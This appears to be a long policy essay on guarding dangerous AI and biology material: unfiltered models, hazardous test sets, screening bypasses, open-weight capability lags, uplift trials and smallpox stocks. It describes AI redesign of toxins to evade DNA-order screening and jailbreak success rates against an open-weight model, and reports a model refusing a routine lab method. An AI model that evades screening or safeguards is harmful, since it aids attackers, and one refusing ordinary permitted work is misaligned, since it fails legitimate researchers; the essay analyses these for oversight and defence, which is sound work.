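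The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the health department's emergency-preparedness office. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the planned implementation date.

The new policy bans federal funding for work that earlier policies only subjected to review. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the ban covers seven outcomes, including helping an agent spread, undermining vaccines and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban applies to any pathogen that researchers might use to produce such an outcome, whether or not it is on a list.

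Reviews happen at several points:

1. Before applying for money, researchers assess the risks and benefits of the work and flag anything that might fall under the ban.
2. Before funding or work can begin, everyone involved, including the institution and the agency, must attest that the project is outside the banned categories.
3. A review board examines proposals that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
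4. Once work has started, the lead researcher has to keep checking whether it has moved into a banned category.

Anyone who breaks the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research can lose federal funding and the right to new life-science grants for five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The review board may be less independent than ASPR suggests in calling it an independent third party, since CIDRAP describes it as a government board that the funding agencies will establish.

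Rules that describe dangerous outcomes instead of relying on a list are harder to evade by choosing an unlisted virus, but their boundary is less clear. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

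The ban doesn't apply to privately funded research, though a working group will consider how to cover it. The policy also leaves AI mostly unregulated. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will form a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology, including research done entirely on computers.

Most of these controls apply before or during an experiment. ASPR lists protecting knowledge gained from high-risk experiments among the policy's aims, but its summary names no custodian for that knowledge and says the policy is not intended to impede publication. A private group that paid virologists to write test questions would probably fall outside the policy. Journal editors who received papers like the two from 2011 would still have to find a custodian themselves.

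### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for sequences from known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this screening. They used the tools to "paraphrase" toxins such as ricin, changing the sequence while trying to preserve what the protein does. Some of the thousands of variants got past the screening software. The researchers worked only on computers, so they could not say how many variants would have been poisonous.

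They spent ten months working confidentially with screening companies and biosecurity groups on fixes, and did not publish until the fixes were widely used. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares this to how researchers handle a newly found software flaw, which they usually keep quiet until a patch is ready.

Publishing the work still posed a problem, because other scientists could not fully check it without data and code that might help someone probe the screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to release. It then gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) helped to create. NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience* describes IBBIS as independent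 and gives Geneva as its planned headquarters. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper in October 2025.

A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS, giving her identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. IBBIS divides the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the software most open to abuse. Before receiving anything, an approved researcher signs an agreement written for her case, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.

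Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage, distribution and the running of the programme in perpetuity. Under Microsoft's plan, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft doesn't say how many people have applied or how many the committee has approved. Its account is good evidence that someone can design such a scheme and get a leading journal to accept it, but much weaker evidence that the committee makes good decisions or that outside scientists get what they need. Every steward should publish its annual number of requests, approvals and refusals, and the typical wait, since none of those figures would help an attacker.

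The scheme avoided several of the problems of 2012. The custodian was in place before the paper came out and, as a Swiss nonprofit, it does not have to answer American freedom of information requests. The fixes also reduced the harm a theft could do, because many companies had already repaired the weaknesses described. The same approach would suit jailbreak prompts, since developers can patch their models too, but it would suit weapons answers less well, because no patch can make dangerous facts about a virus harmless.

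### Two ways of sorting material into tiers

IBBIS's scheme covers material from one study. A general steward would need a rule for assigning material to tiers, and two proposals from early 2026 offer models for such a rule.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts the data used to train biological AI models into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Some of the same researchers published a version of the scheme in *Science*. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a model's abilities depend on its training data, and cite experiments with Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and it did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When other researchers trained it further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants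 of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main added condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is most of biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that threaten animals survive, change hosts or evade detection | Proof of identity, and a hardware key |
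| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use, inside a protected environment |
| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening of the user beforehand, and closer monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their programs to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records in a similar way.

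The scheme would cover only new data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who helped propose IBBIS, agrees with that limit because trying to remove published data from the internet would probably fail and would hurt public health work. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when laboratories need to share data quickly.

They admit that their levels are preliminary. They assume that data from experiments on how a virus behaves matter more than its genetic sequence, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, the most closely guarded levels would protect much less than intended.

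Their definitions have another weakness. They criticise existing policy for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", which people will judge differently, but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They want an expert board to replace it with objective rules about virus families, types of data and quantities. Until someone writes those rules, two committees could easily put the same dataset in different tiers.

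The other proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI by Carter and Butchello (2026), covers the AI tools instead of the data. It sorts the tools into four risk levels and sets different conditions for people who receive a full copy of a tool and those who use it through a hosted interface.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have a full copy | Who may use it through an interface |
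|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool that predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | A general model of many species, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | A tool that redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments | The same, with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

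Leaving the tool on the host's servers lowers the conditions by one level, because the host can monitor its use and keep its safeguards in place. At level 2, a user might need only a working email address and an affiliation to prove legitimacy. Level 3 could add a video call or identity document and some sign that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a full copy at level 4, the custodian would also check the project's plans, perhaps by reading grant documents and phoning a colleague.

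A steward for AI test material could borrow from both. The data levels are the better guide for test sets because they separate general knowledge from information that makes a pathogen more dangerous, while NTI's framework is the better guide for models because it separates using a model from possessing it. But NTI's checks would be too weak for a capable helpful-only model. Carter and Butchello note that even their strictest level requires less of users than DNA companies require of customers who order risky sequences, partly because a computer tool supplies no physical material. That reason doesn't apply to a helpful-only model that can write attack software, since it can cause damage without a laboratory.

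An academic reviewing both proposals in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) objects that university promotion committees reward openly released software, and that it took years to persuade them to do even that. A scientist who put a model behind access controls would probably get less credit and would have to keep the service running. A steward would take over the upkeep, but universities would still have to start counting a controlled release as a publication.

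### Who pays for the steward, and who checks it

An endowment like Microsoft's is a better source of money than annual grants, because a donor who has already paid cannot threaten to stop, but it works best for cheap tasks. If a steward can safely spend 4 percent of its endowment each year, it needs $5 million to cover $200,000 a year for storing files and reviewing applications. Running large AI models for its users at $10 million a year would require another $250 million. A steward with those costs would probably have to ask AI companies or governments for more money.

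The depositor can also have other ties to the steward. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists an IBBIS employee, Tessa Alexanian, among the contributors to the research. Such overlap is understandable in a small field, and someone who knows the material can help judge difficult applications. But an applicant might want the data to show that the study was wrong, and people who worked on it should not decide that request. A pooled fund, with several companies paying in and none choosing the committee, would help with the financial ties but not with these personal ones.

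Microsoft describes a committee to judge applicants but no outside body to inspect IBBIS. The GAO criticised the select-agent programme because its two agencies owned laboratories they oversaw, and the same criticism applies here. A steward that investigates its own leaks has a reason to understate their seriousness. An outside auditor could read the steward's access logs, test its security and take complaints without needing a copy of the material.

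Bloomfield and colleagues would give more of this work to the state. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, whose rules would bind private laboratories as well as federally funded ones. The board could enforce its decisions, whereas a nonprofit can only withdraw access or sue for breach of contract. But the board would be easier for a president to pressure. It would be better for the state to write the rules and inspect the steward, and for the steward to keep the files and choose the users.

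Even a steward in Geneva would be subject to some government control. Fouchier needed a Dutch licence to send a manuscript to an American journal, and in June 2026 an American export order cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Material from an American company could remain subject to American export rules after it reached Switzerland. A steward would need licences or exemptions in advance from the main countries involved. Otherwise, it could suddenly be unable to keep its promise to treat applicants equally.

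### Whether a steward could hold model weights

A steward could store an unfiltered model like any other large file, but guarding it and making it useful would be much harder. A nonprofit would have to defend the weights against the same state hackers the developer faces, without the developer's security staff. To run the model, it would have to buy expensive chips or rent them from a cloud company, which would become another party to trust. New models also appear every few months, so developers would have to keep sending replacements.

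The steward's copy would also give thieves a second target. The main gain would be that the company could no longer cut off an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

A steward could achieve most of that without holding the weights. The developer would run the helpful-only model on its own servers, and the steward would decide who could send prompts to it. The developer would agree beforehand to admit anyone the steward approved. It could suspend a user only for a stated security reason, and the steward would review each suspension. This would fix the most serious fault in developer custody, which is that the company being evaluated chooses its evaluators. The developer could still see the questions unless the parties used something like a secure enclave, hardware that hides each side's data from the other. The developer could also break its promise, so a law would be safer than a contract.

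Test sets are a better fit for a steward. They are small and cheap to store, and many come from groups that have little money for security. Like a public tester, a steward could also run the same set on every company's models.

### What stops an approved user from passing material on

A signed promise is the main safeguard for anything a user can download. Carter and Butchello suggest that licences for level 2 tools should allow sharing only with other legitimate users, and that licences at levels 3 and 4 should forbid all sharing. They prefer a signature to a box that people tick without reading. Such agreements probably work well for university scientists, who could lose their careers by breaking them, but they would do little to stop a spy or someone who steals a careless student's laptop.

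Bloomfield and colleagues propose hidden marks that would let officials trace a leaked copy to its source. A steward could do this with test questions by writing 10 of the 200 in two equivalent wordings. Choosing one wording for each would give 1,024 different versions, enough for every borrower to have a unique one. But a thief could remove the marks by asking a language model to reword everything, and two dishonest borrowers could find them by comparing their copies. A fake question, different in each copy and left out of the score, would be harder to remove because it would still be recognizable after rewording.

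Marks help identify who leaked a copy but cannot undo the leak. The steward should therefore not send out copies of the most dangerous answers. Many users don't need them. An evaluator could connect a model to the steward's system and receive its score on the virology test. A virologist who wants to check the answers has to read them, and the steward can't prevent her from remembering them. It could at least show her 20 answers instead of 200, in a room without phones.

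Access can also add up over time. A user might get a few questions for each of ten small projects and end up with most of the set. The steward would need to judge each request together with everything the user and perhaps her close colleagues had already received.

### How excluded researchers can object

Judging legitimacy by affiliation favours people at famous institutions. Experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that scientists at new or poorly funded organisations, especially in the Global South, would be disadvantaged, and one wanted a person to review applications instead of an automatic check. Another said some scientists may be afraid to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A steward that promised not to give applicants' names to governments would reassure them, although a court might still order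 it to hand the names over.

The NIH's committees for human genetic data show how such a system can go wrong. Scientists have waited months for decisions and complained that some seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body.

Microsoft's account of the IBBIS scheme does not mention a way to appeal a rejection. A private nonprofit generally has no legal duty to give a rejected applicant a hearing, so the deposit agreement would have to grant that right. The steward could give written reasons within, say, 30 days, and an outside panel with access to the material could overrule it. If the panel agreed that the applicant should not have a copy, it could still let her submit her analysis for the steward to run. That would matter most to a critic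 trying to show that a published test was flawed, since otherwise only the people who wrote the test and the people who approved its users could check it.

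## The case for openness, and what a leak would add to what is already public

If a safety test's questions are online, a researcher who suspects the test is flawed can download them, run them on the model and check the company's score without anyone's approval. Under the other arrangements, somebody decides who may make that check, and supporters of openness don't think anyone should have that power. They also point out that unfiltered models already circulate freely. In their view, secrecy keeps little from attackers and mostly hinders honest researchers.

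*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, which gave other researchers a reason to choose milder problems. Longpre and colleagues quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which wrote that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework".

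They wanted companies to promise not to sue or suspend people doing good-faith safety research, and suggested letting universities or nonprofits vouch for the researchers. A company could agree to all of that without publishing a helpful-only model. The embedded programmes of 2026 don't resolve their complaint, though, because they admit only evaluators the company has chosen.

Biologists have the clearest evidence that secrecy and caution burden honest people. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how two researchers asked several models in September 2026 about a routine method for removing human cells from patient samples, so that sequencing picks up the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave full answers. The expert of the pair graded the better of those two answers at 85 percent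 and Claude Opus 5's answer at 75 percent. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. A filter caused the refusal, and vetted access to a less filtered model would have solved the problem. But the example also supports the broader point, because anyone with bad intentions could have used the same open models.

Some open-weight models refuse very little before anyone alters them. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Closed products can help attackers too. Investigators obtained attack plans from such products in GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

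In late June, while the American export order against Anthropic's models was still in force, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that secrecy had become pointless. Intelligence allies had just warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks, and he agreed with them that "the genie is out of the bottle". His conclusion was premature, because GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking that month, and CAISI still judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Whether secrecy is pointless depends on the size of that gap and how quickly it closes.

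The benefits of openness are easier to establish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs open weights for some of its own safety research. These examples support publishing models on purpose but not leaking them, because a leak gives thieves the weights without giving honest universities the right to use them.

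### What the early public test sets released

Three test sets from 2024 show how researchers first tried to publish hazardous material safely. HarmBench, co-developed by the Center for AI Safety, published 510 harmful requests and a classifier for judging models' replies. Earlier jailbreak papers had each used their own prompts, so nobody could compare their results without a common public list. HarmBench had no answer key to protect, because the classifier only had to recognise whether a model had complied.

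HarmBench also tested whether models would reproduce copyrighted text. It could not publish the books and lyrics, so it released digital fingerprints of them, which let a tester detect a copied passage without having the original. Fingerprints cannot protect weapons answers in the same way, because they recognise only nearly identical text and a model can word a correct answer in many ways.

AgentHarm, from the company Gray Swan and AISI, tested whether models would carry out harmful jobs that take several steps, such as a fraud. Its 110 basic tasks used simulated tools, so a model that agreed to send a threatening email did not actually send one. The makers published some tasks and kept others private, to see later whether models had memorised the public ones. They also marked the files with a canary, a unique string of characters that developers can search for to keep the test out of their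 training data. The canary works only if developers choose to look for it, and it does not stop people from reading the files.

WMDP was the most sensitive of the three because it included answers. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions covered biology, chemistry and hacking. To measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it, WMDP asked about related subjects that a weapon builder would probably also have to know, and left out questions that specialists thought too sensitive. A collection of biology papers for training models to forget such knowledge was available only on request. Testing this way assumes that a model's knowledge of the related subjects tracks its knowledge of the dangerous ones. That seems reasonable for a model that learned everything from the same textbooks, but less so for one whose developer deliberately removed particular topics.

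Evaluators now tend to combine public and private sets. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets to measure how much AI models help beginners. The staff who collected the data could see the answers to only two sets, both already public. Each set had a code name to make cheating harder. A few participants still found public questions posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data early on one set, Humanity's Last Exam.

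Public questions may also inflate some models' scores. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten on the private ones. The difference could be due to data contamination, or to the private tests measuring harder things.

Anyone can repeat an evaluation that uses a public test set, but the result becomes less informative each year. An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by keeping a harmless set private while it is in use, then publishing it once a replacement is ready. Outsiders could then check the old scores and look for badly written questions. Sets with dangerous expert answers would still need a custodian, or tiered release through a steward.

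### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An attacker can already use open-weight models for free, so how much a leaked model would add depends on how much more capable it is than the best of them.

The most recent general estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The measured lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. None had by 3 December, when the lag reached 93 days.

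Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the closed models just below and above it as GPT-5.4, with 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, with 162 in April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

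Epoch's figure, like Raschka's 93 days, counts back from the date of the study, not from the open-weight model's release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares release dates instead. It puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI considers the simulated-network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

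Other general measures are close to Raschka's. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla calculated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. These are averages, but a leak matters most for the rare abilities of the most capable models. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when American and British officials tested it in July on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, it never achieved the most severe outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

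Such a gap can also close suddenly. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could do this too by late September. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and its finding that attackers could get round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts also makes Anthropic's own products look good. But others have confirmed that GLM-5.3 can build such attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which it turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

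None of these studies measures a lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. For biological weapons, the best evidence comes from trials with people.

### What trials with people have found

An uplift trial gives one group an AI model and another group only their usual tools, then compares how well they do. These three trials from 2026 are the most useful here.

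| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 153 novices, eight weeks in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core work with AI, 6.6% without | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices, questions and computer tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |
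| Beam | 20 people writing a plan | The open-weight Kimi K3 | No significant difference | One person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points |

Only the first study clearly used unfiltered models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions, on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

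Only four people with AI and five without it finished, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Participants with AI got further through most steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times was plausible. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

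*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations and finds that wrong advice was a cause of the beginners' failures, which might otherwise be blamed on a lack of practical skill that no chatbot can supply. The models of mid-2025 often made mistakes such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same problems. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much a model stolen today would help a beginner, and a repeat with current models might well find a larger effect.

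The trial by Zhang and colleagues measured written and computer work, where AI helped a great deal. On three of the four test sets for which they had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Although the models had their ordinary safeguards, almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed. If filtered products already provide that much, an unfiltered copy of the same model would add less than one might expect, at least for questions like these.

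The two results are compatible, because answering a question about a virus is much easier than growing one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study. It also distinguishes lone amateurs, who mainly gain information, from states, which may gain less in proportion but could do much more with a small improvement because they already have specialists and laboratories. States are also the most likely to steal well-guarded weights, so trials on novices may be testing the wrong people.

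Earlier trials were smaller and used weaker models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a RAND study of 15 teams planning biological attacks, some with the chatbots of summer 2023 and some without, which found no significant difference between them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which one more person completed the work with ChatGPT than without it.

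Nearly all these trials compare AI users with people who have no AI, which is a flaw when the question is what a leak would add. That baseline was sensible in 2023, but someone planning an attack in December 2026 can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has also become difficult to keep AI away from the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such studies, notes that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use chatbots after hours.

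Before launching a model called Beam, its developer rightly used Kimi K3 as the baseline, asking whether Beam would give a novice more help in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial, with only 20 participants, was too small to support that conclusion because it would miss all but a very large difference. A better trial would directly measure what a leak adds by giving one group a helpful-only model from a leading developer and the other the best open-weight model, with enough people to detect a moderate effect.

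### OpenAI's worst-case model

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to answer a similar question without human participants. To see what a skilled attacker might turn the model into, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. Eric Wallace and colleagues described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

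This worst-case version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly ahead of the open-weight models of the time on some biology tests but did not surpass the best of them at hacking. OpenAI took these results as a reason to release the ordinary weights, but it did not release the worst-case version.

Those two decisions are consistent. Even if attackers could make the dangerous version themselves, they would need expertise, computing power and time to match what OpenAI's staff had done, and most people who download a model have no such team. Publishing the finished version would have given everyone the result without that work. An unfiltered model can therefore be worth guarding even when its ordinary version is public, if somebody has put a lot of work into making it more capable. A version that only refuses less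 is hardly worth guarding in that situation, because others have already published plenty of those.

The study has limits as evidence. OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it, and a better-funded attacker might have got more out of the model. Its comparison also went out of date within months, as stronger open-weight models appeared. Still, it measured the difference that a release would make, which is more useful than a list of everything a model can do. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a year later Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of a stronger model, GLM-5.3, to complete safety work.

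### How long guarding one model would matter

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. A thief who stole the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 that day would have had a better model than any available for download.

For general abilities, such as writing code or explaining science, the advantage lasted 64 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up on 4 November. For hacking, a lag of four to seven months would mean a match between 1 January and 1 April 2027. In early December 2026, a rule requiring Anthropic to guard this model would therefore already have lost much of its value for general abilities but would still matter for hacking. For biology, no one has a measured date.

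Epoch's scores give a rough check on the hacking estimate. The closed leaders rose from 157 in March to 171 in October, or about two points a month. GLM-5.3 is 11 points behind them, so if open-weight models improve at the same speed, they will reach 171 in five or six months, around the end of March 2027. Progress comes in jumps, so the true date could easily be months earlier or later. Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, and no open-weight model had matched that by late October, although Anthropic thought GLM-5.3 could already do the same kind of work.

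Counting from launch dates also understates the lead a thief could gain. A developer has a helpful-only version for weeks or months before the product launches, so a theft during internal testing would give the thief a longer lead than one at launch. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Even a few months' delay can be worth the expense for hacking, because defenders can use the time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became public. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for the same reason. If a thief posted a stolen model online, everyone would have it at once, and the preparation time would end. A delay helps less against biological weapons, which no patch can stop, but it allows time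 to improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile medicine.

This suggests giving each custody rule an end point based on the dangerous ability rather than a general score. A custodian who relaxed the controls on Mythos 5.1 when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it overall would have acted too soon if Kimi was still worse at hacking. An independent tester could run the best open-weight models every few months on the tests that justified the controls, and the custodian could relax the controls once those models scored close to the restricted one.

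### Why leaked answers age differently

A hazardous test set covers far less than a model, which a thief could ask about anything. A set of 200 virology questions with expert answers would teach a thief only about those 200 problems. Its advantage is that an expert has checked the answers. A novice in Active Site's trial had no good way to tell that a model had recommended the wrong DNA. A correct answer key would have shown the error if it covered that question, and its owner could also use it to judge which free models to trust on similar questions.

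A leaked answer key would add most on the questions that public models still get wrong. As those models improve, they will give more of the same answers for free, and the key will lose value, much as the weights do. But a custodian can't assume that the key has lost its value just because open-weight models have caught up on average. They may still get wrong the questions that experts chose for their difficulty. The custodian can check by running the best open-weight models on the set, on its own machines. If they answer 180 of the 200 questions correctly, the remaining 20 need most of the protection.

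Even that test slightly understates the value of the key, because a novice who gets an answer from a free model still doesn't know whether it is one of the 180. Leaking a prompt list like HarmBench's, by contrast, adds almost no harm, even on the first day.

Withholding software could also lose its value if AI agents learn to rebuild it from a published description. AISI and SecureBio built a test of this for biological tools, described in AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), and AISI expects agents to get better at it. Guarding a program whose developers publish a detailed account of how it works may then delay access only by the time an agent takes to rebuild it.

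## The case for holding less, and whether tests need the real thing

Custody rules determine who guards dangerous material once it exists. A simpler precaution is to make and keep less of it, since nobody can steal a helpful-only model that was never trained or leak a test set that has really been deleted.

Holding less would mean that a developer trains a helpful-only version only when a planned test needs one, and that evaluators use harmless stand-ins wherever those give the same information. Every unfiltered model and hazardous test set would have a deletion date from the day it was made. Evaluators would also store answers separately from questions, so that a thief would have to break in twice to get both. Developers seem to have room to cut back, since Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of just one model, Claude Opus 4.6, from different points in its training.

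Storing the answers separately from the questions protects some tests much better than others. World Class Bio, a test from SecureBio, has 96 questions on very rare expert knowledge, and graders compare each written answer with a list of points it must and must not contain. Without that list, a thief has only the questions. In a multiple-choice test, the right answers are already among the options, and a good open-weight model could pick out many of them without the key.

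The main worry about holding less is that tests with safer material may give wrong results. Virologists have had a similar dispute about smallpox since the 1980s.

### How 75 smallpox stocks became two

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The variola virus, which causes it, infects only people, so after that it survived only in laboratories. WHO's eradication commission asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to approved centres (Moss and Smith, 2021, *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication*). Seventy-five laboratories held the virus in 1975, according to Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov (2022, *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*). By 1984 only two still did, the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose stock later moved to the Vector laboratory in Siberia. WHO inspects both sites every two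 years. In spring 2026, its inspectors found nothing at Atlanta that needed immediate correction.

In 1986 a WHO committee concluded that even these two stocks were unnecessary, and destruction seemed close. One member had consulted about 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. The committee thought cloned pieces of the virus's DNA would be enough for future diagnosis and research, an early version of the argument for harmless stand-ins.

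| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | A WHO committee sets a deadline of December 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee still favours destruction but postpones it |
| 1996 | The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, sets a date of June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly keeps the stocks temporarily, for essential research |
| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirms destruction without a date and agrees to return to it in 2014 |
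| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the stocks, with a review by 2029 |

Destroying the smallpox virus had support, but disagreements between countries kept delaying it. In 1994 all ten committee members agreed that the danger of an outbreak or biological warfare outweighed the benefits to research, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. In 2011 Iran led the opposition to a plan, backed by the United States and Russia, that would have waited until 2016, MyJoyOnline reported.

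Genome sequences replaced live smallpox virus for part of the work, allowing scientists to develop sensitive diagnostic tests using data from about 50 samples. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that in 2018 most members of its advisory committee saw no further need for live virus in vaccine development beyond studies already approved. Members were divided on whether diagnostics still required it, but most thought drug development did. They particularly wanted a second antiviral that worked differently from tecovirimat, which American regulators had just approved.

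By 2021 regulators had approved a second drug, Tembexa, yet the virus stocks remained. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the purposes endorsed in 2024 were smallpox preparedness and work on mpox, a related disease. Those may be good reasons, but they are so broad that it is hard to say what result would make the virus unnecessary.

*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues for destroying the official smallpox stocks held by the United States and Russia. While those stocks exist, hostile states can cite them to justify their own weapons programmes. If the stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate.

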